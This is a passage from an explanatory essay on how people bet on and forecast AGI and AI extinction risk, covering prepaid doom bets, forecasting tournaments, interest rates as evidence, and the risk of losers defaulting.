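These are exactly the terms of the original bet. Omar has paid Ruth $150 early, but just as much money still depends on the outcome in 2046. The contract therefore ends the wait only if the bettors come to agree or decide not to make the new bets. Besiroglu expected most disagreements to end early because the new bets would give people a strong reason to form accurate beliefs. That may be true of questions where evidence accumulates steadily. A commenter, Dagon, doubted that an opponent would get closer to the truth about a claim nobody could test in the meantime, and thought the two sides should bet on shorter-term outcomes instead.

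Another commenter, MichaelStJules, observed that one bettor could owe the other money even if neither had changed their mind. If Ruth had believed 50% and Omar 20% all along, Omar would still owe her $150 after five years, because the original odds were much closer to his view than to hers. Besiroglu replied that in any bet, the person who gets more favorable odds expects to gain more. That is a fair defense of the contract to the bettors, but an onlooker could mistake the payment for evidence that events had favored Ruth. The friend should publish the bettors' beliefs both at the start and after five years, so that people can see whose have changed.

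MichaelStJules also noted that someone with other bets on the same question might be able to profit from the forced ones. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later asked whether a bettor would have to accept new bets from anyone. Besiroglu had meant only the original opponent, because accepting bets from the public would be "quite the commitment".

### Selling early, or betting on something nearer

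If Ruth buys a prediction-market contract on AGI by 2046 at 20 cents and the price reaches 45 cents in 2031, she can sell it and more than double her money. MichaelStJules suggested this as an alternative to Besiroglu's contract. Another suggestion was to bet on how a forecast, such as the Metaculus community's, will change over a few years, if enough people contribute to it to prevent manipulation.

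With either method, Ruth is betting that other people will come to agree with her. She could lose money despite being right about AGI if nobody else sees it coming by 2031, or profit from a burst of enthusiasm even if she is wrong. If Wegener had held a contract on continental drift, he probably couldn't have sold it for a profit before he died. Selling early works best for a dissenter who is only slightly ahead of everyone else. It also requires a buyer, and markets that take years to settle tend to have few traders and a wide gap between buying and selling prices.

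Ruth and Omar could instead follow Dagon's advice and look for an event in the next year or two that is more likely under one of their theories than the other. Suppose Ruth gives a 70% chance that an AI will run a small online shop for six months without help by the end of 2028, and Omar gives it 30%. If it happens, an onlooker who began with equal confidence in both theories should put 70% on Ruth's. But the onlooker would learn much less about the chance of AGI by 2046 if Omar's doubts were mainly about robots and scientific research.

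Some disagreements don't lead to usefully different short-term forecasts. Moll already expects rapid progress in AI capabilities, so a bet on next year's benchmarks would do little to distinguish his view from MacAskill's. People who disagree sharply about the 2040s may expect much the same from the next two years. They then have to wait or find evidence that neither has thought of.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with records of how well different kinds of forecasters do. It describes an early example, a study by Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated while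 superforecasters were still underestimating progress on benchmarks, a difference that a single 20-year bet could not have shown.

### Paying people to predict each other

With reciprocal scoring, organizers can reward forecasters within weeks, even on a question about 2100. They divide people into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Suppose Omar must predict the other group's median for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. If that median is 4%, he gets a larger reward for answering 5% than for answering 20%. If everyone expects the other group to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to work hard on the question itself.

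This is a sensible way to get people to think carefully about 2100 when they would otherwise have no financial reason to, but it is a bad way to reward a dissenting forecast. If Omar believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group to say 4%, he will expect to score best by writing 4%. The method also can't detect an error that both groups share, because each group will score well for predicting the other's mistake.

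The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and superforecasters disagreed about explosive growth. The experts specialized in different threats to humanity, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the end of the century.

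The organizers hoped that the short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, lists this approach as a possible tool for long-range forecasting, along with extrapolating from nearer milestones. The approach works only if someone who is good at predicting 2025 will also be good at predicting 2100.

### What the tournament showed by 2025

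By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute analyzed the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes on four measures, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

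| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad result shows how reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters for hiding what they believe. Suppose a superforecaster had privately given AI a 40% chance of a gold medal by 2025. She would have earned more by writing 8.6% if the organizers had paid her for matching the experts' median, but more by writing 40% if they had paid her for accuracy after the event.

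On each of these questions, the experts gave two to four times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all came from the same few years of unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so their combined weight is probably closer to that of a single question, though it still favors the people who expected faster progress.

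Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts overestimated the progress of climate technology more. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tons, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A tournament with many such questions rewards Caplan's habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, so its results may not be much of a guide to who understands AI.

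The institute also sorted participants by short-term accuracy and compared their views of the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the tournament has not yet vindicated either the people who fear AI or the skeptics. One reason may be that 38 questions on several subjects are a weak test of judgment about AI in particular. Someone can also be right about mathematics benchmarks and wrong about whether a machine that passes them is dangerous, so asking about more benchmarks would not test judgment about the danger.

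More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the result will hardly separate the two groups, because the experts gave it 91% and the superforecasters 99%.

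## Bets on extinction and payment in advance

Organizers can score forecasts about 2030 in 2030 only if people are still alive. Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone before then has no use for an ordinary bet, because they couldn't collect if they were right. People who expect AI to make everyone rich have a milder version of this problem, since they would win when they least needed the money. The usual break-even probability is correct only if a dollar won is worth as much as a dollar lost, which isn't true for these bettors.

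### What a dollar is worth to the winner

Suppose Ruth stakes $100 against Omar's $400 on the claim that AI will have made almost everyone rich by 2040. Let *v* be what a dollar is worth to her if she wins, as a fraction of what it is worth if she loses. She breaks even when 400*pv* = 100(1 − *p*), which gives

*p* = 1/(1 + 4*v*).

| Worth of a dollar if Ruth wins, compared with if she loses | Probability she needs at 4:1 |
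|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| A tenth | 71% |
| Nothing | 100% |

This favors Omar, who would pay with dollars he hardly needed. If a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to him too, he should take the bet even if he thinks Ruth has a 70% chance of winning. An onlooker who read the odds in the usual way would conclude that Omar put her chance below 20%.

The distortion is small in the growth bet between MacAskill and Moll. A year of 15% growth would make Americans about 15% richer, and if money loses value in proportion, MacAskill's break-even probability rises only from 20% to 22%. The distortion is much larger in Karnofsky's bet with Caplan, where the break-even probability is 17% before adjustment. If ordinary growth would double world output by 2044, and a dollar's value to Karnofsky falls in proportion as the world gets richer, he would need a 29% chance of winning a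 bet only on output quadrupling. He would need just 5% for a bet only on output halving, because a dollar would be worth more to him in that poorer world.

Money could also become more valuable after AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over workers' jobs and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Workers in that economy might need their savings more than before, so someone who expects such an economy could sensibly accept worse odds than the usual calculation suggests.

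The bottom row of the table is extinction. Ruth could not gain from this bet even if she were certain of winning, because she would not be alive to collect. Omar could safely offer her odds of a million to one, because he would never have to pay.

### Payments that change direction

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed an "apocalypse bet" that lets someone who predicts a catastrophe collect before it happens. Suppose one person thinks gold will become worthless in 2020 and another thinks it will keep its value until 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value then, the first person pays back two ounces a year for the next decade. Each of them comes out ahead if gold becomes worthless when they predicted.

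Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would produce an estimated date for the apocalypse, which for him included the arrival of a friendly AI that made money pointless. The contracts could not distinguish between kinds of apocalypse, but he thought people could ask the traders why they had bet. If the market's date was around 2080, he planned to bet on an earlier one with as much money as he dared.

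Hanson objected that the market would only measure interest rates. Someone who takes an ounce of gold now and repays two ounces in ten years is borrowing at 7.2% a year. People may accept that rate because they are impatient or because they doubt they will ever have to repay, and it is very hard to distinguish these motives from the rate. One reader imagined an old hedonist who didn't care about his heirs and would take the pessimist's side because he expected to die soon. Yudkowsky suggested making the bettors' estates liable for the payments. Hanson was interested in a market for very long loans, but pointed out that its traders would consider whatever seemed most relevant to the price, which might not be AI.

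Yudkowsky eventually added a note to the proposal acknowledging that Hanson had shown why it wouldn't work. In *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong discussion from 2012, he called the objection "a bit knockdown" and wrote that he should have said "Oops." That discussion was about a simpler version by the economist Garett Jones, in which the pessimist gets all the money at the start and, if the world survives, returns it with interest and a penalty. The person who posted Jones's idea had offered such bets to colleagues who feared that the world would end later that year, but none had accepted.

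### The optimist pays first

Yudkowsky had conceded Hanson's point, but in January 2017 he made a prepaid bet of the kind Jones had described. Caplan sent him $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

Under the terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. He had been willing to bet on complete extinction, but Yudkowsky wanted to allow for a few survivors in mine shafts. Caplan also wins if someone who controlled an AI deliberately used it to end the world, because Yudkowsky was predicting a disaster caused by an AI that nobody controlled. If everything looks normal in 2030, neither man can argue that they are living in a simulation or that a hidden AI is deceiving them.

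The best-known bet on extinction is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky, the pessimist, believed. He was partly joking when he asked for it. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky asked for the bet to exploit this pattern and save the world, and made Caplan say so in the announcement. He also cautioned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view about 2030, though he thought people might read something into his feeling that survival until then was the most he could reasonably ask for.

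Colbourn had said that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. His opponent in the 2024 bet was Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities who put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Caplan announced a second bet with Colbourn in *Bet On It* on April 21, 2026.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Repayment before inflation adjustment | Length | Yearly real rate |
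|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 after the end of 2027 | 3.7 years | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 3.7 years | 21% |

The last column gives the yearly growth rate, after inflation, that turns the first payment into the second. All three pessimists' debts double, but Colbourn's doubles more than three times as fast as Yudkowsky's. The real rate for the 2024 bet is approximate because the bet adjusts an amount in euros by the American price index. Caplan pointed out that the new terms were much better for him than the old ones. He added that, from a pessimist's point of view, they should look worse to him, because AI had progressed faster since 2017 than most people expected.

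A reader of Caplan's first announcement described a different kind of bet with Yudkowsky. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human values and the world survives anyway. If nobody ever builds one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10. This is closer to a real test of his views than the bet with Caplan, because he doesn't have to pay if AI is just slow to arrive. If the reader wins, money will also still have some use, although possibly not much.

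### A loan with all the interest at the end

It is tempting to work out a break-even probability for Yudkowsky in the usual way. Suppose savings earn a real return of *r*, so that he normally regards $100 today as worth 100(1 + *r*)^*T* dollars in *T* years. If his probability of extinction is *p*, his expected repayment is 200(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T*/2.

At a 5% return, this gives about 6% for Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan and 40% for Colbourn's bet with Grilo. Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%, so the bet seems to favor him. But the result depends heavily on the return. At 2%, Yudkowsky would need a 35% chance of extinction to break even. At 7%, someone certain that the world would survive could take his side, invest the $100 until it grew to $241, repay $200, and keep the rest.

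A more serious problem is that most people have other ways to get $100 to spend before the end of the world. If Yudkowsky withdrew it from savings earning 5%, he would be $189 poorer in 2030 if he was alive, whereas the bet would leave him $200 poorer. Neither would leave him worse off if everyone was dead. Withdrawing his savings is therefore the better choice whether he puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 99%. The break-even formula applies only to a pessimist who has no savings to withdraw and cannot borrow.

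An ordinary loan works in the same way, since banks can't collect after extinction either. The economist Scott Sumner asked Caplan how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* makes the same comparison. Someone who receives $100 and repays $200 in ten years has taken out a loan at 7.18% a year, with all the interest due at the end. Extinction would cancel the debt, and so, in effect, would a utopia where nobody cared about money. The pessimist should therefore look for the lowest interest rate, however likely they think doom is.

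The probability of extinction doesn't affect the optimist's decision either. If everyone died, Caplan would lose the repayment, but he would also lose the $100 if he had invested it instead. He should prefer the bet if it pays more than his savings would, after allowing for the chance that Yudkowsky defaults. Caplan acknowledged this at the time, describing the bet as primarily a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Two people who agreed about the risk of extinction could make the same bet, as long as one of them could borrow only at a higher rate than the other earned on savings.

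### Colbourn's defense

One of the critics who thought Colbourn could have borrowed more cheaply estimated that he would have had to repay about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him. His income was small and irregular, so lenders had already refused him a mortgage on a house he owned and rented out on Airbnb. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, though he feared the rate might rise above 15%. At those rates, the debt would have grown to between €14,200 and €16,700 by the end of 2027, well below €20,000 plus inflation. But the bet spared him the risk that the lender would sell his cryptocurrency if its price halved.

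Colbourn also thought that Grilo's €10,000 would do much more to prevent a catastrophe in 2024 than twice that amount would at the end of 2027, because PauseAI could spend it while there was still time to influence AI policy. This is a good reason to want money early, but it applies equally to money from a cheaper loan. Grilo suggested that a pessimist should borrow from ordinary lenders until their terms become as bad as those of the available bets, and then use both.

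Colbourn could have sold some of his investments instead. But if he expected them to more than double on average, as he hoped, keeping them and taking the bet would have made sense even if he saw no chance of extinction. So his expectations for start-ups and cryptocurrency explain the bet about as well as his fear of AI does.

Caplan draws a harsher conclusion from the comparison with loans. He writes that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their view seriously. Some pessimists have done this on a small scale. Kokotajlo's family has left a student loan unpaid, and he bought a car on the longest available credit when he could have paid cash. But few lenders will give anyone a large unsecured loan that isn't due for 15 years.

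The inference also requires a very high probability of extinction. Suppose a four-year loan costs 10% a year after inflation and savings earn 5%. By the formula above, adjusted for the cost of the loan, borrowing to spend is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction within four years is above 17%. Someone who put it at 10% would be right not to borrow, even though they would also be right to call that an emergency. Someone who put it at 50% would still have an even chance of living with the debts. And a person who wants to prevent extinction, or cares about a family that may survive, has little reason to spend the money on pleasure.

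### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Being paid in advance helps less if money becomes useless before anyone dies. Kokotajlo once gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the world would pass a point of no return, after which nobody could prevent an AI catastrophe. People might go on living normally for some time afterward, but he could no longer buy what he cared about. When someone asked whether he would still want money for himself and his family, he replied that he would probably have enough to get by.

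In early 2025, Grilo offered Kokotajlo an even bet of $10,000 that superintelligence would not arrive by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected it around then, but he declined because he would be risking money from before AGI to win money from after it. If he valued money before AGI five times as much as money after it, he would have needed an 83% chance of winning to break even. A forecaster can therefore decline an even bet on their own median date and still be sincere about the forecast.

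Kokotajlo also rejected a prepaid version because he could get a loan at a lower rate. Grilo calculated that, with savings growing at 5% and a 90% chance of repayment, an optimist could let the debt take up to 12 years to double, which is about 6% a year. A pessimist who can borrow below that rate has no reason to accept, so Grilo agreed that Kokotajlo would do better with a loan. Kokotajlo had made several small prepaid bets anyway, worth about $1,000 in total. He said that they were irrational as investments and that he made them to prove he was serious.

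He needed help more than money, so he suggested labor as the stake. He would find capable people who expected AGI later than he did and ask them to act as if he were right for five years, after which he would act as if they were right. As in a prepaid bet, they would deliver first, so he would have their help during the years when he thinks it matters. This would probably be hard to arrange, because people are unlikely to spend five years on a project they think is misguided.

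Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster, made a bet that required neither money nor labor. Kokotajlo designs machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to carry out most of his ideas in place of human engineers within four years, while Erdil thought this would probably take more than 15. They agreed that Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, and that Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's if it didn't. These stakes don't lose value after AGI, but the bet settles only how soon AI will be capable, not whether it will be deadly.

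### Betting on policies that might help

A pessimist can also look for bets that pay out in worlds where people are more likely to survive. One proposal on LessWrong is to bet that governments will adopt protective policies, such as a US moratorium on new data centers before 2030 or a serious agreement on AI between the United States and China. The pessimist would then win money when they have a better chance of living to spend it, and lose money when it may soon be useless.

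Suppose Ruth gives a moratorium a 10% chance. She expects an 80% chance of survival if it passes and 30% if it doesn't, and she has no use for money if everyone dies. For each dollar she stakes, she needs to win *x* dollars, where

0.1 × 0.8 × *x* = 0.9 × 0.3.

This gives an *x* of about 3.4, although someone indifferent to the fate of the world would want nine dollars for an event with a 10% chance. If Ruth accepted 4:1, an onlooker would infer that she gave the moratorium at least a 20% chance, but the bet is good for her because her odds don't match her forecast of the policy. The onlooker would also learn little about her fear of extinction, since some people bet on moratoriums because they follow Congress.

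The argument changes if Ruth wants the money to reduce the risk rather than for herself. One commenter argued that such money is most useful when policies are decent but more work remains, and less useful when excellent policies have already removed the danger or when nothing is close to passing and the cause is hopeless. Ruth would then have to work out which side of the bet pays in the middle case. Another commenter noted that she couldn't spend her stake on campaigning while the bet was open, and that the stake would offer a small reward to anyone who could block the moratorium.

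Others have suggested betting on smaller harms, so that people are still alive to settle the bets. One offered to bet that the rate of deaths caused by AI would exceed 0.001 per 100,000 people by 2050, which is about 80 deaths worldwide. Someone could easily win this bet and still be wrong about extinction.

### What interest rates reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used interest rates to forecast AI in one of the two essays that won first prize in Open Philanthropy's contest. If people expected to be dead or much richer in 20 years, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so real rates would rise. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that transformative AI was probably a long way off, unless markets were badly wrong. Their academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the theory.

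In a simplified version of the standard model, which ignores uncertainty about growth, the real interest rate is roughly

ρ + δ + γ*g*.

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance that money stops mattering, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, raising the growth forecast from 2% to 10% raises the interest rate by eight points. A 5% yearly risk of extinction adds about five points. If every saver had shared Colbourn's estimate of an even chance of extinction by the end of 2027, lenders would have needed about 21% a year just to offset that risk, which is also the return on his bet with Grilo.

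In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call the two ways for money to stop mattering "doom" and "bliss", and show that both affect prices identically in their model. So even a very high interest rate would not reveal whether investors expected doom or bliss.

Yudkowsky objected that investors who foresee extinction have little reason to bet on it. A bond trader who made the bet would not live to collect if it happened, and would be embarrassed and perhaps out of a job if it didn't. The trader can profit only if other people become convinced while there is still time to spend the money. On this view, low interest rates show only that investors don't expect the public to panic in the next few years. Another critic estimated that tens of millions of people would have to cut their saving before rates moved much, and compared interest rates to a poll of the upper middle class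 in rich countries.

This objection is strong if the catastrophe is sudden. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* took up Cowen's challenge about why pessimists weren't trading on their beliefs. The essay argues that those who expect to persuade others can profit as opinion moves toward them, but its author came to agree that people who expect no warning have no bet available. The objection is weaker if AI first causes several years of rapid growth or visible disasters, because rates could then rise while traders were still alive to benefit.

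People who expect a great deal from AI might also have reasons not to borrow. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing. For example, someone who expects AI to produce a cure for their disease may want to save for it, since they can't buy it today at any price. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?* explains that people who fear for their jobs may also save more, which lowers rates. Two of the bank's economists, Arellano and McKay, doubt that households are behaving as they do in the models.

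Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released AI models. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. Taken at face value, each release lowered investors' yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points, or made them expect slower growth. Fifteen such reductions would lower that yearly probability by about two points in total. Unless expectations recovered between releases, investors must have begun 2023 expecting surprisingly dramatic effects from AI. It seems more likely that other news moved the bond market on some of those dates, although Andrews and Farboodi found similar falls in the yields of inflation-protected and corporate bonds.

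Long-term rates have since risen. In August 2026, the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2007, according to The New York Times' *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields*. Five large technology companies had already issued more than $200 billion of bonds that year, compared with an average of less than $30 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Analysts also blamed the federal deficit and the war with Iran. In May, Dolan's *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world* had argued that markets might be starting to account for AI investment and the productivity growth it could bring.

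These explanations hold even if no one expects extinction or 15% growth. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centers push up interest rates just as companies building railways would. The part of the rise that might reflect AI's long-term effects also looks small. Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026) reports that the New York Fed's estimate of the neutral real rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy, rose from 1.36% in early 2025 to 1.65% in the second quarter of 2026. Analysts thought the true figure was higher but couldn't say by how much. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

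The evidence suggests that most savers aren't preparing for either an AI catastrophe or an AI utopia. Their behavior is weak evidence against forecasts that AI will soon and visibly transform the economy, because investors would have had time to notice the change and profit from it. It is even weaker evidence against forecasts of a sudden catastrophe.

### Only the survivors can keep score

If Yudkowsky and Caplan are alive on January 1, 2030, Caplan will be able to announce another win, and people will probably cite it for years, as they cite Ehrlich's loss to Simon. Yudkowsky could not announce a win, because no one would be left alive to hear it. A pessimist who makes such a bet draws attention to the danger now, but risks losing credibility later if the danger was real and the date was wrong.

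Under the terms of the 2017 bet, Caplan wins unambiguously if even one person is left on the surface of the Earth, so Yudkowsky would officially lose if AI killed 99% of humanity. Caplan would also win if someone deliberately ended the world with an AI under their control, though no one would be left to record it.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% in each decade, and a pessimist who knows this makes one prepaid bet per decade. The pessimist will lose every bet whose result anyone survives to record. Those results would look like the reverse of Caplan's betting record, even though the pessimist's forecasts were exactly right.

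Survivors can still learn something if the pessimist stated a probability, as Colbourn did. If he and Grilo are both alive at the end of 2027, Grilo will have given that outcome about twice the probability that Colbourn did. That would be modest evidence against Colbourn's forecast, regardless of the size of the stake. Yudkowsky attached no probability to his bet with Caplan, so survivors in 2030 won't be able to make this comparison.

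## Getting paid: default, death and insolvency

Grilo wins his bet with Colbourn if both are alive in January 2028, but he will still have to collect the money. A winner can go unpaid if the loser refuses to pay, has no money or has died, or if an institution holding the stakes has failed.

The best evidence about refusal to pay comes from climate bets, because many have already ended. In 2005 the climate scientist James Annan bet two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003. It was, but Waldman (2018), in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, reports that the physicists wouldn't pay. Bashkirtsev proposed a new bet for $100,000, which Annan declined because he doubted he would be paid. Gavin (2021), in *Don’t climate bet against the house*, a post on RealClimate, adds that the two had since stopped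 answering Annan's emails. The same post describes a bet for charity against the blogger Pierre Gosselin and his readers, who thought the 2010s would be no warmer than the decade before. Gosselin and some of the readers paid, but many did not.

An honest loser may be unable to pay, especially if the event that decides the bet also makes them poorer. For example, someone who bets against an AI crash while keeping their savings in AI shares will owe money just when those savings have collapsed.

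A bettor's death doesn't always prevent payment. The investment banker Matthew Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel in 2010, in 2005 dollars. It averaged about $71. Simmons had died that August, but the colleagues handling his affairs checked the figures and awarded the money to Tierney and to Julian Simon's widow Rita, who had taken half the bet, according to Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010). In a Swedish bet on global warming, death ended the contest early. A reader of Gavin's post and the blogger Per Welander had bet on four successive five-year periods, with smaller stakes at first because the early results would be mostly noise. Each man won one period before Welander died, and the two most informative periods no longer counted. Caplan and Karnofsky's terms also cancel payment if one of them dies, but a judge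 will still name a winner.

FTX collapsed two months after the Future Fund announced its prizes, which showed how quickly a rich institution's promise can become worthless. Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long bet. An institution with a 1% chance of failing each year has an 18% chance of failing within 20 years.

### How much default a bettor can afford

In an ordinary bet, the possibility of default raises the winner's break-even probability. Suppose Ruth stakes $100 against Omar's $400, and neither pays until the end. If she would certainly pay, but there is only a probability *q* that Omar would, she breaks even at

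100/(100 + 400*q*).

When *q* is 80%, the break-even probability is 24% instead of 20%. The same adjustment applies to MacAskill's growth bet, which has the same odds and is unsecured. If Omar defaults, Ruth doesn't receive the $400 but keeps her own $100.

Someone who bets against extinction has more to lose from a default, because they have already paid. In June 2024, Grilo worked out how much default risk he could tolerate (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). He assumed that a global share fund would earn 5% a year after inflation, so his €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 in 3.67 years. Colbourn had promised €20,000, so Grilo needed to receive at least 60% of it on average.

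More generally, let *A* be the advance, *R* the repayment after inflation, *r* the real return on other investments and *T* the length of the bet in years. If the optimist expects a fraction *d* of the repayment never to arrive, the bet is worthwhile when

(1 − *d*)*R* > *A*(1 + *r*)^*T*.

Grilo could therefore tolerate a *d* of up to 40%. He expected about 10%, which would reduce his real return from 21% a year to about 17%. These figures are averages, so a 60% chance of full repayment counts the same as a guaranteed repayment of 60%, although a cautious person would want a safer promise.

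Colbourn later made a similar agreement with two repayment dates. In return for a $5,000 donation to PauseAI US, he promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation (bruce, 2025, *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*). He owes each payment only if more than a billion people are alive at the time.

| Prepaid bet | Share of the repayment the optimist needs, at a 5% real return |
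|---|---|
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 60% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 60% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | 74% |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 94% |

Even a small chance of default would make Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky worse than investing the money, which would have nearly doubled it over 13 years. In bruce's agreement, the first installment alone would recover nearly 60% of the value of the advance, and missing it would warn that the second might not be paid either. But Colbourn has to return some of the money sooner, when he thinks it can do the most good.

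### A believer's reason to keep nothing back

Sasha, a commenter on Grilo's announcement, argued that anyone who thought the world was almost certainly about to end would be irrational to accept such a bet in good faith. A selfish person wouldn't worry much about a few years of bad reputation, and an altruistic person would want to spend every euro on preventing the catastrophe and deal with the embarrassment in the unlikely event of survival. The optimist may therefore be less likely to get the money back the more sincerely the pessimist believes in imminent extinction.

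Colbourn answered that he put the probability of doom at only about 60%, and that even at 90% he would object to this way of thinking, because the danger from AI came from people exploiting shared resources for short-term gain. Grilo considered whether Colbourn would withhold the repayment and spend it on reducing AI risk. He thought this unlikely because he expected the world to look about as risky at the end of 2027 as in 2024, so Colbourn would not be much more worried. That expectation is also a forecast about AI, and AI has advanced so quickly since he made it that Colbourn may well be more worried by the time he has to pay.

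The obvious remedy is for the pessimist to lock up the repayment at the start. Suppose Colbourn had €20,000 in savings and wanted to give PauseAI as much as possible immediately.

| Arrangement | Money he could give PauseAI now |
|---|---|
| No bet | €20,000 |
| Bet with nothing locked up | €30,000 |
| Bet with €10,000 locked up | €20,000 |
| Bet with €20,000 locked up | €10,000 |

If he had to lock up the whole repayment, the bet would halve what he could give. Yudkowsky had pointed out to Colbourn that locking it up would leave him with no obvious financial gain, and at least two commenters on Grilo's announcement agreed.

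Locking up half of the repayment doesn't solve the problem. Colbourn would have no more to give than if he had never made the bet, and Grilo would be sure of only €10,000, less than the €12,000 he needed. If the locked money earned 5% a year, it would grow to €12,000 and Grilo would just break even, but Colbourn would still gain nothing. If the optimist doesn't trust the pessimist to repay, any deposit that makes the bet worthwhile for the optimist must be at least as large as the advance, which leaves the pessimist with no extra money to spend.

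Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his money for more than five years anyway, because he thought there was about an even chance of surviving that long. Locking up money he didn't intend to spend would make little difference to him. But he could also have given some of that money to PauseAI without betting, as the critics recommended.

### What each safeguard costs

Colbourn preferred to rely on reputation, the cheapest safeguard. He said he valued his public reputation more than the amounts he was betting, but acknowledged that others couldn't be expected to take his word for it. Annan had also relied on reputation, hoping that Mashnich and Bashkirtsev would value theirs above $10,000. Reputation probably works better as a safeguard when the loser must keep dealing with people who know about the bet.

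Gavin noted that bets stop distinguishing sincere claims from insincere ones if people make them with no intention of paying. Suppose Omar accepts a bet at even odds but knows there is a 25% chance that he would pay if he lost. He then needs only a 20% chance of winning to break even, instead of 50%. If he would never pay, he can accept any odds, so nobody can infer his beliefs from his willingness to bet.

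Escrow prevents a loser from refusing to pay. In December 2020, one reader of Gavin's post bet $1,000 on who would be inaugurated as US president the following month. A neutral third party held both sides' cashier's checks, and the reader got the money without trouble. The same reader had also won a couple of $100 bets on temperature but had yet to collect. The election bet lasted less than two months, but over 20 years escrow can cost a great deal in lost returns, and the bettors need a holder who will still be solvent and honest at the end.

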